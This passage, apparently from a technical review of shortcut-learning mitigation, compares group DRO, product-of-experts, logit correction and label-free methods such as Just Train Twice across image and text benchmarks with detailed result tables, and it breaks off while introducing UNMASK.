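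Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, train a classifier to predict the group instead of the label. During training, they add a multiple of the log of each group's share to that group's logit, then they sum the weights of the groups that share a label. They prove that this method is also optimal for group-balanced error. None of these results concerns the worst group, so when the groups differ in difficulty, logit correction has the same target as balancing rather than the target of group DRO.

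### Offsets compared with weights

Liu and colleagues argue that logit correction works better than balancing in large networks, although either should work if they have the same target. For two classes, logit correction changes the loss on an example with margin $m$ from $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$ to $\ln(1 + e^{\Delta - m})$, where $\Delta$ is the log of the ratio of the other class's share to the correct class's share among examples with the same shortcut value. In the toy problem, $\Delta$ is 2.94 for a conflicting photograph and −2.94 for an aligned one, so the rare conflicting photographs need a larger margin to reach the same loss.

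Liu and colleagues compared the approaches on Corrupted CIFAR-10, which has small photographs of ten kinds of object, each usually shown with its own type of image distortion. They used the version with 5% conflicting examples and trained only the last layer of a pretrained network. Group-balanced accuracy was 20.8% with ERM, 23.8% with reweighting and 30.2% with logit correction. When they trained the whole network with known groups, the scores were 39.5%, 42.1% and 54.3%.

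This advantage should shrink if training continues long enough. When $m$ is large, the corrected loss is close to $e^{\Delta} e^{-m}$, which is the ordinary loss multiplied by a fixed weight. Zhai and colleagues showed that such weights stop mattering once a network fits all the training data. The benefit of the offsets must therefore arise earlier, and the stopping point may matter for logit correction too.

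### Scores against group DRO

Neither paper uses group labels for training in its main experiments. Liu and colleagues train a second network at the same time, with a loss that emphasises easy examples, and treat its predictions as the shortcut values. They also use Group MixUp, which creates extra examples for the rare groups by blending each rare image with a common one of the same class.

Tsirigotis and colleagues first pretrain a network without labels, then train a linear classifier on its features. This classifier tends to rely on the shortcut, so they use its predictions in place of the shortcut values. The main network starts from the same pretrained weights. For Waterbirds, they use a network pretrained on ImageNet instead.

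The table shows worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and CelebA and group-balanced accuracy for the other tests, in per cent. The percentages for Corrupted CIFAR-10 are the proportions of conflicting examples.

| Test | Group DRO | Logit correction | Logit adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.4 | 90.5 | 86.1 |
| CelebA | 88.9 | 88.1 | 86.5 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 33.4 | 34.6 | 34.4 |
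| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% | 38.3 | 37.3 | 62.5 |
| sMPI3D, 3 colours per shape | 46.0 | 45.0 | 80.5 |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, logit correction scores within a point of group DRO, even though it uses no group labels for the training data. Logit adjustment does somewhat worse, but it uses no group labels for validation either. The group DRO scores for these two benchmarks in both papers come from earlier work, so small differences mean little.

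Logit correction had a clearer lead on Colored MNIST, where each handwritten digit usually has its own colour. With 0.5% conflicting examples, it scored 71.3% to group DRO's 63.1%, and with 5% it scored 91.2% to 84.2%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 5% conflicting examples, group DRO led 57.3% to 54.6%.

Both logit correction and Group MixUp contribute to these scores. Liu and colleagues tested them separately and together on a dataset of face photographs where the label is age and the shortcut is gender. Accuracy on the conflicting examples was 56.9% with ERM, 63.2% with Group MixUp alone, 66.5% with logit correction alone and 69.7% with both.

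The largest gap in the table also has a different cause. Tsirigotis and colleagues built sMPI3D from photographs of a robot arm holding a coloured object, and the task is to name the object's shape. Each shape appears in only three colours during training, so half of the 36 combinations of shape and colour never occur. Group DRO cannot put weight on a group without examples, and it scored 46.0%, slightly below ERM's 47.7%. Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute their own method's 80.5% to pretraining, because on this dataset their classifier was a poor substitute for the true shortcut values. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, pretraining made little difference to ordinary training but helped considerably when they combined it with logit adjustment.

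### What each method needs

Logit correction worked with weaker regularisation than group DRO. Liu and colleagues used the standard penalty on Waterbirds. Clark and colleagues kept their main models' usual settings and did not stop training early.

The computing requirements are harder to compare. Group DRO adds little time per epoch, but in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* it often needed several hundred epochs, and sometimes over a thousand, before the results were stable. The computation PoE needs depends on the bias-only model, which may be a small linear classifier or, as in Mathew's experiment, a network as large as the main one.

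| Method | Labels for training, besides the class | Bias-only model | Validation data | Regularisation | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Group of every example | None | Group labels, to choose penalty and stopping point | Strong penalty or early stopping | Like ERM per epoch, sometimes many epochs |
| Balancing by reweighting | Group of every example | None | Group labels | Strong penalty or early stopping | Like ERM |
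| Balancing by subsampling | Group of every example | None | Group labels | Standard is nearly enough | Less than ERM |
| PoE with a known shortcut | None | Required, and should be well calibrated | No challenge data for plain PoE; the learned mixin's penalty needs tuning on such data | Standard | One extra model, often small |
| Logit correction | None | Second network, trained at the same time | Group labels | Standard | Two networks |
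| Logit adjustment without group labels | None | Linear classifier on pretrained features | Class labels only | Tuned penalty and stopping point | Pretraining, then fine-tuning |

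## Training when groups or shortcuts are not labelled

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example and PoE needs a bias-only model, so both require someone to identify the shortcut first. Researchers have built versions of both that remove this requirement. Most of these train a first network in a way that makes it rely on the shortcut, then use its errors or confidence in place of the missing labels.

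Training data alone cannot show which features are shortcuts. A dataset of cows and camels with a background feature and an outline feature looks the same whichever is the shortcut, and a method that always discards the background would fail on a task where the background mattered. Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) prove this point in *Nuisances via Negativa* by constructing two families of distributions that share a training distribution. Any model that beats chance throughout one family does worse than chance somewhere in the other. Every learning algorithm therefore has some task where it is at most 50% accurate on one of the test distributions, even though a robust model would be 90% accurate on all of them. A method without group or shortcut labels has to assume something about how shortcuts differ from core features.

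The usual assumption is that networks learn shortcuts first. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) tested this on Colored MNIST by training some networks to name the digit and others to name the colour. When 99% of the training digits had their usual colour, a network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on a test set with every combination of digit and colour in equal numbers, compared with 96.4% when digit and colour were uncorrelated in training. A network trained on the correlated images to name the colour scored 99.97%, so the correlation did not harm colour recognition. The pattern was the same on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where networks scored 22.7% for naming the object and 98.3% for naming the distortion. When the correlation did harm accuracy, the loss on examples that followed it quickly fell to almost zero, while the loss on examples that broke it first rose and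 fell only later.

### Upweighting the first network's errors

The simplest method built on this observation comes from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*:

1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second network on all the data, with each of those examples repeated $\lambda$ times.

The method assumes that the first network, stopped early, gets the conflicting examples wrong because it relies on the shortcut. If it used only the background to tell cows from camels, its errors would be exactly the 5% of photographs where the background is misleading. Including each of these photographs 19 times in the training data would give aligned and conflicting photographs equal total weight, as balancing does when group labels are available.

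The method can do harm if the first network uses the core feature. Suppose the outline is right for 98% of photographs and the first network relies on it. Its errors are the 2% with misleading outlines. If each of these appears 19 times in the enlarged training set, the outline is right for only $98/(98 + 38) = 72\%$ of that set, while the background is still right for 95%. The second network would then be more likely to rely on the background.

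On Waterbirds, the first network's errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. This group made up 19.1% of the errors, compared with 1.2% of the training data. Waterbirds on water were also overrepresented, by a factor of 2.4, although the shortcut works for them. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues suspect that this is because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the dataset. Leaving waterbirds on water out of the repeated examples lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so some of the method's benefit seems to come from balancing the classes. Swapping each repeated example for a random member of its group gave 86.0%, so the choice of individual examples within a group mattered little. The errors were much less informative on MultiNLI, where neutral pairs with a negation word made up 2.2% of the errors, compared with 1.0% of the training data.

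Learning from Failure, the method of Nam and colleagues, stands between this approach and PoE. It weights examples, but it takes the weights from a biased network's probabilities and trains both networks at once. The biased network minimises the generalised cross-entropy

$$\ell_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

where $p_y$ is its probability for the correct label. The gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$, so examples that the network already gets right count for more. With $q = 0.7$, the factor is 0.96 at a probability of 0.95 and 0.12 at a probability of 0.05. An early preference for the shortcut therefore reinforces itself.

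The second network uses ordinary cross-entropy with the weight

$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D}$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the biased and second networks' losses on the example. Suppose the biased network gives 0.95 to the animal that the background suggests and the second network still gives 0.5 to each. The weight is then 0.07 for an aligned photograph and 0.81 for a conflicting one.

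When 99.5% of the training digits in Colored MNIST had their usual colour, Learning from Failure raised accuracy from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, with group labels, reached 59.7%. The two label-free methods did less well against group DRO on the standard benchmarks. These are worst-group accuracies in per cent from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
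|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Just Train Twice closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO on average. However, Idrissi and colleagues report higher ERM scores, which suggests that the gap is partly due to tuning.

Just Train Twice also benefits from fixing its list of errors in advance. When Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues replaced the list every ten epochs with the second network's current errors, accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 77.1%. A form of DRO without groups minimises the average loss over the fraction of examples with the highest loss. It reselects those examples at every step and reached only 75.9%.

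Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, derived a weighting of this kind from group DRO. They use only two groups, aligned and conflicting, and minimise the higher of the two average losses. As long as the conflicting group has the higher loss, they train only on conflicting examples. Without group labels, they estimate the probability that an example is conflicting as $1 - b_y$, where $b_y$ is a biased network's probability for the correct label, and sample examples in proportion to this estimate. Clark and colleagues' plain reweighting uses the same weight.

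Han and colleagues initialise the main network with the biased network's parameters so that the conflicting group starts with the higher loss. The sampling probabilities then stay fixed, whereas group DRO would shift weight back to the aligned group if that group's loss became the higher one. On face photographs where 0.5% of the training examples were conflicting, the method improved accuracy on conflicting test examples by 20.87% over ERM and by 6.2% over the best earlier method in their comparison.

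### Groups from clusters

An error list divides the data into two parts, which is crude when there are many groups. Clustering can produce more:

1. Train a network with ERM, often for only a few epochs.
2. Within each class, cluster the examples by the network's internal features or its outputs.
3. Treat the clusters as groups, and train a new network with group DRO or balancing.

In 2020, Sohoni and colleagues proposed forming groups by clustering examples. This assumes that examples with the same shortcut value lie close together in the first network's features or outputs. Joshi, Xue and colleagues tested a later version, SPARE, in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023). SPARE clusters the outputs of a briefly trained network and then samples the clusters evenly. Its developers proved that a strong shortcut largely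 determines a network's outputs early in training.

A related method, EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning), forms groups without clustering. It searches for the split of the data on which the loss is most sensitive to small changes in the first network's outputs, then runs group DRO on those groups. A network that relies on a shortcut is overconfident where the shortcut fails and underconfident where it works, so this split should separate the two kinds of example.

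### Weak networks in place of the bias-only model

PoE needs a bias-only model, which is hard to design when the shortcut is unknown. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) used a weak learner as the bias-only model. This is a small network that reads the whole input, and they assume that a network with little capacity learns mainly shortcuts. Their weak learner was a two-layer BERT with 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million in the main model, and they trained it on MultiNLI in the ordinary way.

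The weak learner reached 67% accuracy on MultiNLI. On HANS it predicted "entailment" almost every time, scoring 99.8% on the entailment half and 0.4% on the non-entailment half. Sanh and colleagues also examined 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence. These errors reflected two shortcuts that had not been specified in training. The model labelled 46% of the examples "contradiction", nearly always when the hypothesis contained a negation word, and 51% "entailment", mostly when the two sentences shared many words.

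PoE with this weak learner raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS from 26.7% to 56.4%, but lowered it on the entailment half from 98.1% to 81.1%. The average of 68.8% is close to the 67.9% that Clark and colleagues obtained with a hand-built model of word overlap. MultiNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.4%. Adding 0.3 times the ordinary loss brought it back up to 83.3%, but reduced the HANS average to 67.9%.

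A hand-built model still did better on FEVER. On the test set where the claim alone does not help predict the label, the weak learner raised BERT's score from 55.1% to 60.0%, while Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reached 66.3% using PoE with a hand-built model.

Limiting a bias-only model's training can have the same effect as limiting its capacity. Sanh and colleagues cite concurrent work by Utama and colleagues, who used a full-sized BERT trained on only 2,000 examples as the bias-only model. The main model scored 55.2% on the non-entailment half of HANS and 80.7% on MultiNLI, similar to the result with a small network.

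Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, saw a flaw in using one weak network for all the labels. Softmax makes the labels compete. If a pair of sentences has neither a negation word nor much overlap, the network rules out "contradiction" and "entailment" and becomes confident in "neutral", although no shortcut points there. PoE then treats the example as one that a shortcut could solve. Their remedy is a separate "bias expert" for each label:

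1. Train a small network on the task in the ordinary way, and record its probability $\rho$ for the correct label of each training example.
2. For each label, train a small yes-or-no network. Weight the examples with that label by $\rho^\alpha$ and all the others by $(1-\rho)^\alpha$.
3. Apply softmax to the experts' outputs and use the result as the bias-only prediction in PoE.

The weights make each expert learn more from the easy examples of its own label and less from those of other labels. The method still assumes that easy examples contain shortcuts, but also assumes that each label's shortcuts are best learned separately. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it scored 72.6% on HANS, compared with 67.9% for a single weak network. It scored 70.0% without the weights and 68.5% without separate experts.

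MultiNLI accuracy was 82.7%, slightly below the single network's 83.3%. When Jeon and colleagues trained the experts for only 10,000 steps, MultiNLI accuracy rose to 83.3% and HANS accuracy was still 71.0%. The improvement on HANS therefore does not simply come from sacrificing in-distribution accuracy.

### Bias-only models from corrupted inputs

Puli and colleagues build a bias-only model by corrupting its input rather than weakening the network. If the corruption destroys the core feature, a model that still predicts the label better than chance must be using something else. Choosing the corruption requires knowledge of the core feature, which is often easier to describe than an unknown shortcut. In natural language inference, for example, meaning depends on word order. "Jon speaks but Bob does not" entails "Jon speaks", but the same words can be rearranged into a sentence that contradicts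 it. Shuffling the words removes this information from the bias-only model's input but keeps the negation words and much of the word overlap between the two sentences.

On HANS, ordinary training scored 63.6%, PoE with a model of the known overlap shortcuts scored 66.3%, and PoE with shuffled sentences scored 66.7%. The difference between the two PoE scores is within the noise, so shuffling did about as well as modelling the known shortcuts. The best version shuffled blocks of three words. Removing the premise instead gave only 64.5%, presumably because overlap cannot be detected from one sentence.

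Corrupting the first network's training inputs also helped Just Train Twice. Shuffling words raised worst-group accuracy on the MultiNLI negation groups from 71.3% to 74.3%. On Waterbirds, shuffling small square patches of each image raised it from 86.5% to 89.0%, but generic changes lowered it, to 75.0% with random cropping and 71.0% with added noise.

The method fails if the corruption leaves part of the core feature intact or removes the shortcut. A bird's beak may fit inside one patch, and then the bias-only model can use it and the main model learns to avoid it. A shortcut that spans the whole image, such as a second animal that often appears beside cows, may disappear with the core feature, and if no predictive features remain, PoE becomes ordinary training.

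### When the weak network learns too much

The weak network must learn the shortcut but not the core feature, which is hard to get right. When Nam and colleagues trained the weak network in Learning from Failure with ordinary cross-entropy, it partly learned to recognise digits, and the final network's accuracy on Colored MNIST fell from 74.0% to 49.9%, no better than ERM's 50.3%. Just Train Twice also uses an ordinary loss for its first network and relies on early stopping to keep it from learning the core feature.

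The damage can be greater in PoE. When Sanh and colleagues increased the weak learner to 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on the non-entailment half of HANS but 3% on the entailment half. It scored 28% on MultiNLI, below chance for three labels.

The toy problem with cows and camels shows how this can happen. If the bias-only model learns both features exactly, with log-odds of $2.94\,s + 2.20\,c$, the main model has nothing left to learn. If the bias-only model learns both but overconfidently doubles the log-odds, the main model has to learn $-2.94\,s - 2.20\,c$ to correct it. The main model then gives the opposite of ERM's answer on every photograph. A large network that fits its training data closely tends to be overconfident on those examples. Sanh and colleagues give a compatible explanation: a stronger weak learner is confidently right on most examples, which then contribute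 little to the gradient, so its few confident errors dominate the gradient.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers* that no single size of bias-only model suits every shortcut. They trained bias-only models of different sizes on examples with a particular known shortcut and tested the main model on examples that contradict it. For MultiNLI pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, the smallest BERT worked best, raising the main model's accuracy from 28.6% to 45.3%, compared with 37.8% for a full-sized BERT. For the wording of claims in FEVER, the full-sized BERT worked best, with 89.8% against 86.9% for the smallest. Some of these scores varied by several points between runs. Choosing the size this way also requires examples on which a known shortcut fails, and weak learners are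 meant to remove the need for that knowledge.

### Slow shortcuts and more groups

Joshi and colleagues built SpuCoSun to test methods on a shortcut that networks learn more slowly. The task is to classify scenes into four types, and the shortcut is an object that an image generator added. In the fast version, each type of scene usually comes with one kind of object, such as golf balls in recreational scenes. The slow version uses three kinds for each type, such as basketballs, golf balls and tennis balls in recreational scenes. The usual objects appear in 98.5% of the training images in each class. Even the slow shortcut is easier to learn than the scene, so ERM does badly on both versions. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

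| Method | Group labels for training | Fast shortcut | Slow shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 21.9 | 29.3 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| SPARE | no | 66.3 | 62.2 |
| EIIL | no | 64.4 | 65.9 |
| Group DRO | yes | 64.7 | 65.5 |
| Group balancing | yes | 64.4 | 69.9 |

With the fast shortcut, the label-free methods match those that use labels. With the slow one, Just Train Twice loses 7.7 points and SPARE loses 4.1. Joshi and colleagues found that the first network already uses some core features early in training, so the methods place more of the rare images in the majority groups. The researchers conclude that inferring groups is harder for slow shortcuts in general, but EIIL's scores do not support this, since it does no worse on the slow shortcut and equals group DRO.

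They also compared datasets with different numbers of groups. UrbanCars has more than one shortcut. SpuCoAnimals, another new dataset, pairs two types of bird and two sizes of dog with typical backgrounds.

| Dataset | Classes | Groups | Just Train Twice | SPARE | EIIL | Group balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 4 | 83.1 | 91.6 | 83.5 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 2 | 4 | 81.5 | 86.5 | 78.9 | 88.6 |
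| UrbanCars | 2 | 8 | 68.3 | 80.5 | 78.9 | 82.7 |
| SpuCoAnimals | 4 | 8 | 57.4 | 61.6 | 64.9 | 69.9 |
| SpuCoSun, slow | 4 | 16 | 55.8 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 69.9 |

Every method has lower worst-group accuracy on the datasets with more than four groups, whether or not it uses group labels, so inferring the groups is only part of the difficulty. Just Train Twice trails balancing by 5 to 7 points with four groups and by 12 to 14 with more. The datasets differ in many other ways, and Joshi and colleagues point out that nobody can change the number of groups without changing something else. The last two rows give identical worst-group and average accuracies for balancing, so one pair may be a copying error.

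### Group labels for validation

Most of these methods train without group labels but still use them to choose settings. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues tuned both Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure for worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5% for Just Train Twice and from 78.0% to 44.1% for Learning from Failure. The labelled validation set can be small, although labelling it requires knowing the shortcut. Just Train Twice reached 86.9% with 119 labelled images, but only 76.0% with half as many.

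Joshi and colleagues likewise used group labels to tune SPARE and EIIL. Puli and colleagues used them to tune Just Train Twice with corrupted inputs, and tuned the corresponding PoE models on 1,000 examples from the HANS training data. The bias experts use a different $\alpha$ for each dataset, and Jeon and colleagues leave open how to tune such settings without leaking information about the shortcut. Tsirigotis and colleagues' logit adjustment is an exception because it needs only class labels for validation.

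Tuning also takes a lot of computation, because each candidate setting requires inferring the groups again and training another network on them. Joshi and colleagues suggest checking the inferred groups against a labelled validation set before training the second network. The accuracy of the inferred groups correlated strongly with final worst-group accuracy, and they estimate that the check would reduce the computation needed for tuning by a factor of about 100.

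## Direct comparisons on the same data

Researchers rarely run group DRO and PoE in the same experiment. Li and colleagues, for instance, compare their method on HANS with PoE, the learned mixin and six other methods, but not with group DRO. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) compares an image method with group DRO and fourteen others, but not with PoE. It takes the baseline scores from the original papers where possible, so the networks and tuning behind them differ.

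Three studies come closer to a direct comparison. The first is *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021).

| Study | Group methods | PoE | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrestha and colleagues | Group DRO, upweighting | A relative, RUBi | CelebA, Biased MNIST, GQA-OOD |
| Korakakis and colleagues | Group DRO, last-layer retraining | Yes | Six text datasets |
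| Ravuru and Srivastava | Last-layer retraining and others, but not group DRO | Yes | MultiNLI with HANS, CivilComments |

### Seven methods with one tuning policy

Shrestha and colleagues compared seven methods against ordinary training. On each dataset, every method used the same network: ResNet-18 for CelebA, a small convolutional network for Biased MNIST, and UpDn, a common question-answering network, for GQA-OOD. They searched over learning rates and penalty strengths, then over each method's own settings, and kept the values that gave the best group-balanced accuracy on validation data.

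Five of the methods need shortcut labels: group DRO, upweighting, RUBi, LNL and invariant risk minimisation (IRM). LNL trains the network so that a second classifier cannot predict the shortcut from the network's features, and IRM trains it to find features that let the same classifier work well in every group. The other two methods, Learning from Failure and spectral decoupling, do not need shortcut labels. Spectral decoupling adds a penalty on the network's outputs to keep it from relying only on the dominant feature.

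RUBi (Reduction of Unimodal Biases) was developed for visual question answering. Like PoE, it trains the main model beside a bias-only model, but it multiplies the main model's logits instead of its probabilities:

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}\big(z_1\,\sigma(c_1), \dots, z_K\,\sigma(c_K)\big), \qquad \sigma(c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the main model's logit for class $k$ and $c_k$ is the bias-only model's score. Suppose the main model gives "cow" and "camel" a logit of 2 each, and the factors $\sigma(c_k)$ are 0.95 for the animal that the background suggests and 0.05 for the other. The scaled logits are 1.9 and 0.1. The correct animal then gets a probability of 86% on an aligned photograph and 14% on a conflicting one, so the conflicting photograph has a much larger loss, as in PoE. But if both logits are zero, the scaling changes nothing, whereas PoE would still predict the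 animal that the background suggests. RUBi's scores are therefore only indirect evidence about PoE. Shrestha and colleagues chose RUBi over PoE and the learned mixin because it did better in their preliminary tests.

They built **Biased MNIST** to test several shortcuts at once. Each image is a grid of nine cells, with a handwritten digit in one of them. The seven shortcuts are the background colour, the digit's colour, the digit's position, the shape of distracting objects in other cells, the colour of those objects, the pattern of a texture, and the colour of that texture. Each shortcut has ten possible values. In training, each shortcut takes the value paired with the digit in 70% of images and one of the other nine values in the rest. In the test set, all seven are random.

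**GQA-OOD** sorts questions about images into sets by answer type and main concept, such as the colours of bags, and divides the answers in each set into common and rare. By default, an answer is rare if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its set. The score is the mean of the accuracies on common and rare answers.

The table gives this score for GQA-OOD and group-balanced accuracy for the other two datasets, in per cent.

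| Training | Shortcut labels | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 80.3 | 42.0 | 44.8 |
| Upweighting | yes | 87.4 | 30.1 | 30.0 |
| Group DRO | yes | 88.5 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| RUBi | yes | 87.2 | 38.9 | 24.1 |
| LNL | yes | 79.2 | 40.6 | 28.6 |
| IRM | yes | 79.8 | 38.7 | 39.3 |
| Learning from Failure | no | 77.8 | 56.6 | 45.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | no | 88.6 | 41.3 | 46.9 |

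Group DRO and RUBi almost tie on CelebA, but they reach their averages differently:

| Training | Men, not blond | Blond men | Women, not blond | Blond women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3 | 42.8 | 95.9 | 83.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.2 | 80.0 | 90.9 | 92.1 |
| RUBi | 96.6 | 68.9 | 94.3 | 89.1 |

Group DRO leads by 1.3 points in group-balanced accuracy and by 11.1 points in worst-group accuracy. RUBi loses less accuracy on ordinary data. When groups are weighted by their shares of the training set, average accuracy is 95.1% for ordinary training, 94.3% for RUBi and 91.1% for group DRO. These results match the difference between the objectives, since group DRO minimises the highest group loss and PoE-like losses are designed to improve the balanced average. However, Shrestha and colleagues ran each method only once on CelebA, and the test set has only 180 blond men.

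### Shortcuts without labels

On Biased MNIST, Shrestha and colleagues labelled one shortcut per run and left the other six unlabelled. The scores above are averages over the seven runs, which vary a lot:

| Labelled shortcut | Group DRO | RUBi |
|---|---|---|
| Background colour | 32.8 | 47.9 |
| Digit colour | 22.6 | 24.0 |
| Digit position | 26.8 | 26.6 |
| Distractor shape | 25.2 | 34.5 |
| Distractor colour | 28.1 | 49.5 |
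| Texture pattern | 24.5 | 43.1 |
| Texture colour | 30.4 | 46.8 |

Shrestha and colleagues write that all the methods that use labels do worse here than ordinary training, which scores 42.0%. This is true on average, but RUBi does better than ordinary training in four of the seven runs, while Group DRO does worse in all seven.

They also measured how much each network relied on a shortcut, taking its accuracy on images where the shortcut agrees with the digit minus its accuracy where the two conflict. For background colour, the gap was 31.2 points after ordinary training. With the background labelled, RUBi cut it to 4.2 points and group DRO to 21.4. RUBi barely reduced the gap for digit colour, which was unlabelled, from 35.9 points after ordinary training to 34.2.

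The unlabelled shortcuts explain why the gains are small, but not why group DRO falls below ordinary training. Tuning may partly explain this. Shrestha and colleagues chose the settings for all seven runs from a single run with distractor shape as the labelled shortcut. The strong penalty that helps group DRO on CelebA did not help here, and they settled on a very weak one.

A network's architecture also affects whether it uses a shortcut. Digit position had little effect on most networks (gaps of 2.2 to 8.7 points) because convolutional networks are poor at using absolute position. When Shrestha and colleagues added layers that supply the coordinates, the gaps grew to between 11.1 and 25.6 points.

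### More labels and more groups

Group DRO and RUBi were both less accurate with all seven shortcuts labelled than with one, even though labelling them all should remove the problem of hidden shortcuts. Group DRO's accuracy fell from 25.2% to 16.6%. RUBi's fell from 34.5% with one labelled shortcut to 27.9% with two and 11.0% with three, and stayed at about 10%, which is chance, with four or more.

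RUBi's collapse probably has the same cause as the failure of Sanh and colleagues' largest weak learner. Each shortcut indicates the right digit 70% of the time, but a majority vote among all seven would be right for about 98% of the training images. The bias-only model can therefore classify nearly all of them correctly without using the digit's shape, which leaves little for the main model to learn.

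Upweighting's accuracy, by contrast, fell to 12.6% with three labelled shortcuts but recovered to 44.0% with seven, slightly above ordinary training. Ten digits and seven shortcuts with ten values each allow 100 million groups. With that many groups, about two thirds of the training images would share their group with few or no others. Those images would get nearly equal weights, which brings upweighting close to ordinary training again.

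GQA-OOD has no agreed list of shortcuts, so Shrestha and colleagues defined the labels in four ways: whether the answer is common or rare, the type of answer, the answer itself, and the combination of answer type and concept.

| Labels | Groups | Upweighting | Group DRO | RUBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common or rare | 2 | 43.3 | 46.9 | 44.1 |
| Answer type | 115 | 26.4 | 10.8 | 5.6 |
| Answer | 1,833 | 26.0 | 28.6 | not run |
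| Type and concept | 133,328 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 22.6 |

Group DRO beats ordinary training by 2.1 points with two groups, but all three methods lose at least 16 points with any of the finer divisions. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that methods with explicit labels do not scale to many groups. But the number of groups cannot fully explain the losses, because group DRO and RUBi both do worse with 115 groups than with 133,328.

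Another possible problem is that the answer type is useful information as well as a shortcut, since a network needs it to answer "What colour is the bag?" with a colour. If RUBi's bias-only model supplies that information during training, the main model gets a weaker signal to learn it and lacks it at test time. The two methods' overall GQA-OOD scores also average different sets of runs. Averaged over the three definitions that both methods used, group DRO scores 25.7% and RUBi 24.1%. Each result comes from one run, with settings tuned on a tenth of the training data.

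### The effect of the validation data

Shrestha and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on the data used for tuning. They scored each candidate network on validation data with

$$\text{Acc}(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}\, \text{acc}_g}{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}}$$

where $p_g$ is the group's share of the data. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives group-balanced accuracy, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the average under the training proportions. With the CelebA proportions, blond men carry less than 1% of the weight at $\alpha = 1$ and about 91% at $\alpha = -1$.

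For each method, nine networks were trained with different learning rates and penalties, and one was then picked for each of seven values of $\alpha$ from −1 to 2. On CelebA, the accuracy for blond men varied most for upweighting, group DRO and RUBi, and least for LNL and IRM, which did not improve on ordinary training. The advantage of group DRO and RUBi on CelebA therefore depends on having validation data that show how well the network performs on the rare group.

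### Group DRO and PoE on six text datasets

Korakakis and colleagues ran both group DRO and PoE to test their own method, which mixes the internal features of common examples with those of rare examples from the same class. They trained BERT five times with each method.

| Test | Ordinary | Group DRO | PoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, after training on MultiNLI | 62.4 | 72.5 | 69.7 |
| FEVER challenge set | 55.9 | 64.1 | 61.9 |
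| PAWS, after training on Quora questions | 33.8 | 52.9 | 51.3 |
| FDCL18, minority groups | 35.6 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| CivilComments-WILDS, minority groups | 63.5 | 69.5 | 69.6 |
| Amazon-WILDS, 10th percentile | 53.8 | 53.3 | 52.9 |

FDCL18 consists of tweets labelled for abuse. Amazon-WILDS contains product reviews, and its score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile.

Group DRO leads on the first three tests by 1.6 to 2.8 points, more than two standard errors in each case. It also loses less accuracy on the in-distribution data for these tasks, averaging 87.1% against 86.5% for PoE and 87.8% for ordinary training. On FDCL18, average accuracy fell from 81.3% to 76.2% with group DRO and to 69.5% with PoE. On CivilComments, the two methods tie on the minority groups, and PoE has the higher average accuracy. Neither method helps on the Amazon reviews.

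This is the most direct evidence available, but Korakakis and colleagues do not state how they defined the groups, what the bias-only models used as input, or how they tuned either method. The missing group definitions matter most for HANS, because group DRO with the usual negation groups would not directly discourage reliance on word overlap. A gain of 10 points therefore suggests that the groups reflected overlap in some way. If they did, the results may depend as much on the quality of the groups and the bias-only model as on the two objectives.

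Another of their results is hard to interpret. With 5% of the training labels wrong, accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.9% to 41.8% with ordinary training and from 84.3% to 35.9% with group DRO. Group DRO is expected to suffer more from label noise, but such a large fall from so little noise is surprising for any method. They did not include PoE in this test.

### UNMASK: the same discovered shortcuts for both families

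Ravuru and Srivastava avoid some of this uncertainty by deriving the groups and the bias-only model from one list of shortcuts. Their system, UNMASK, finds the shortcuts in four steps:

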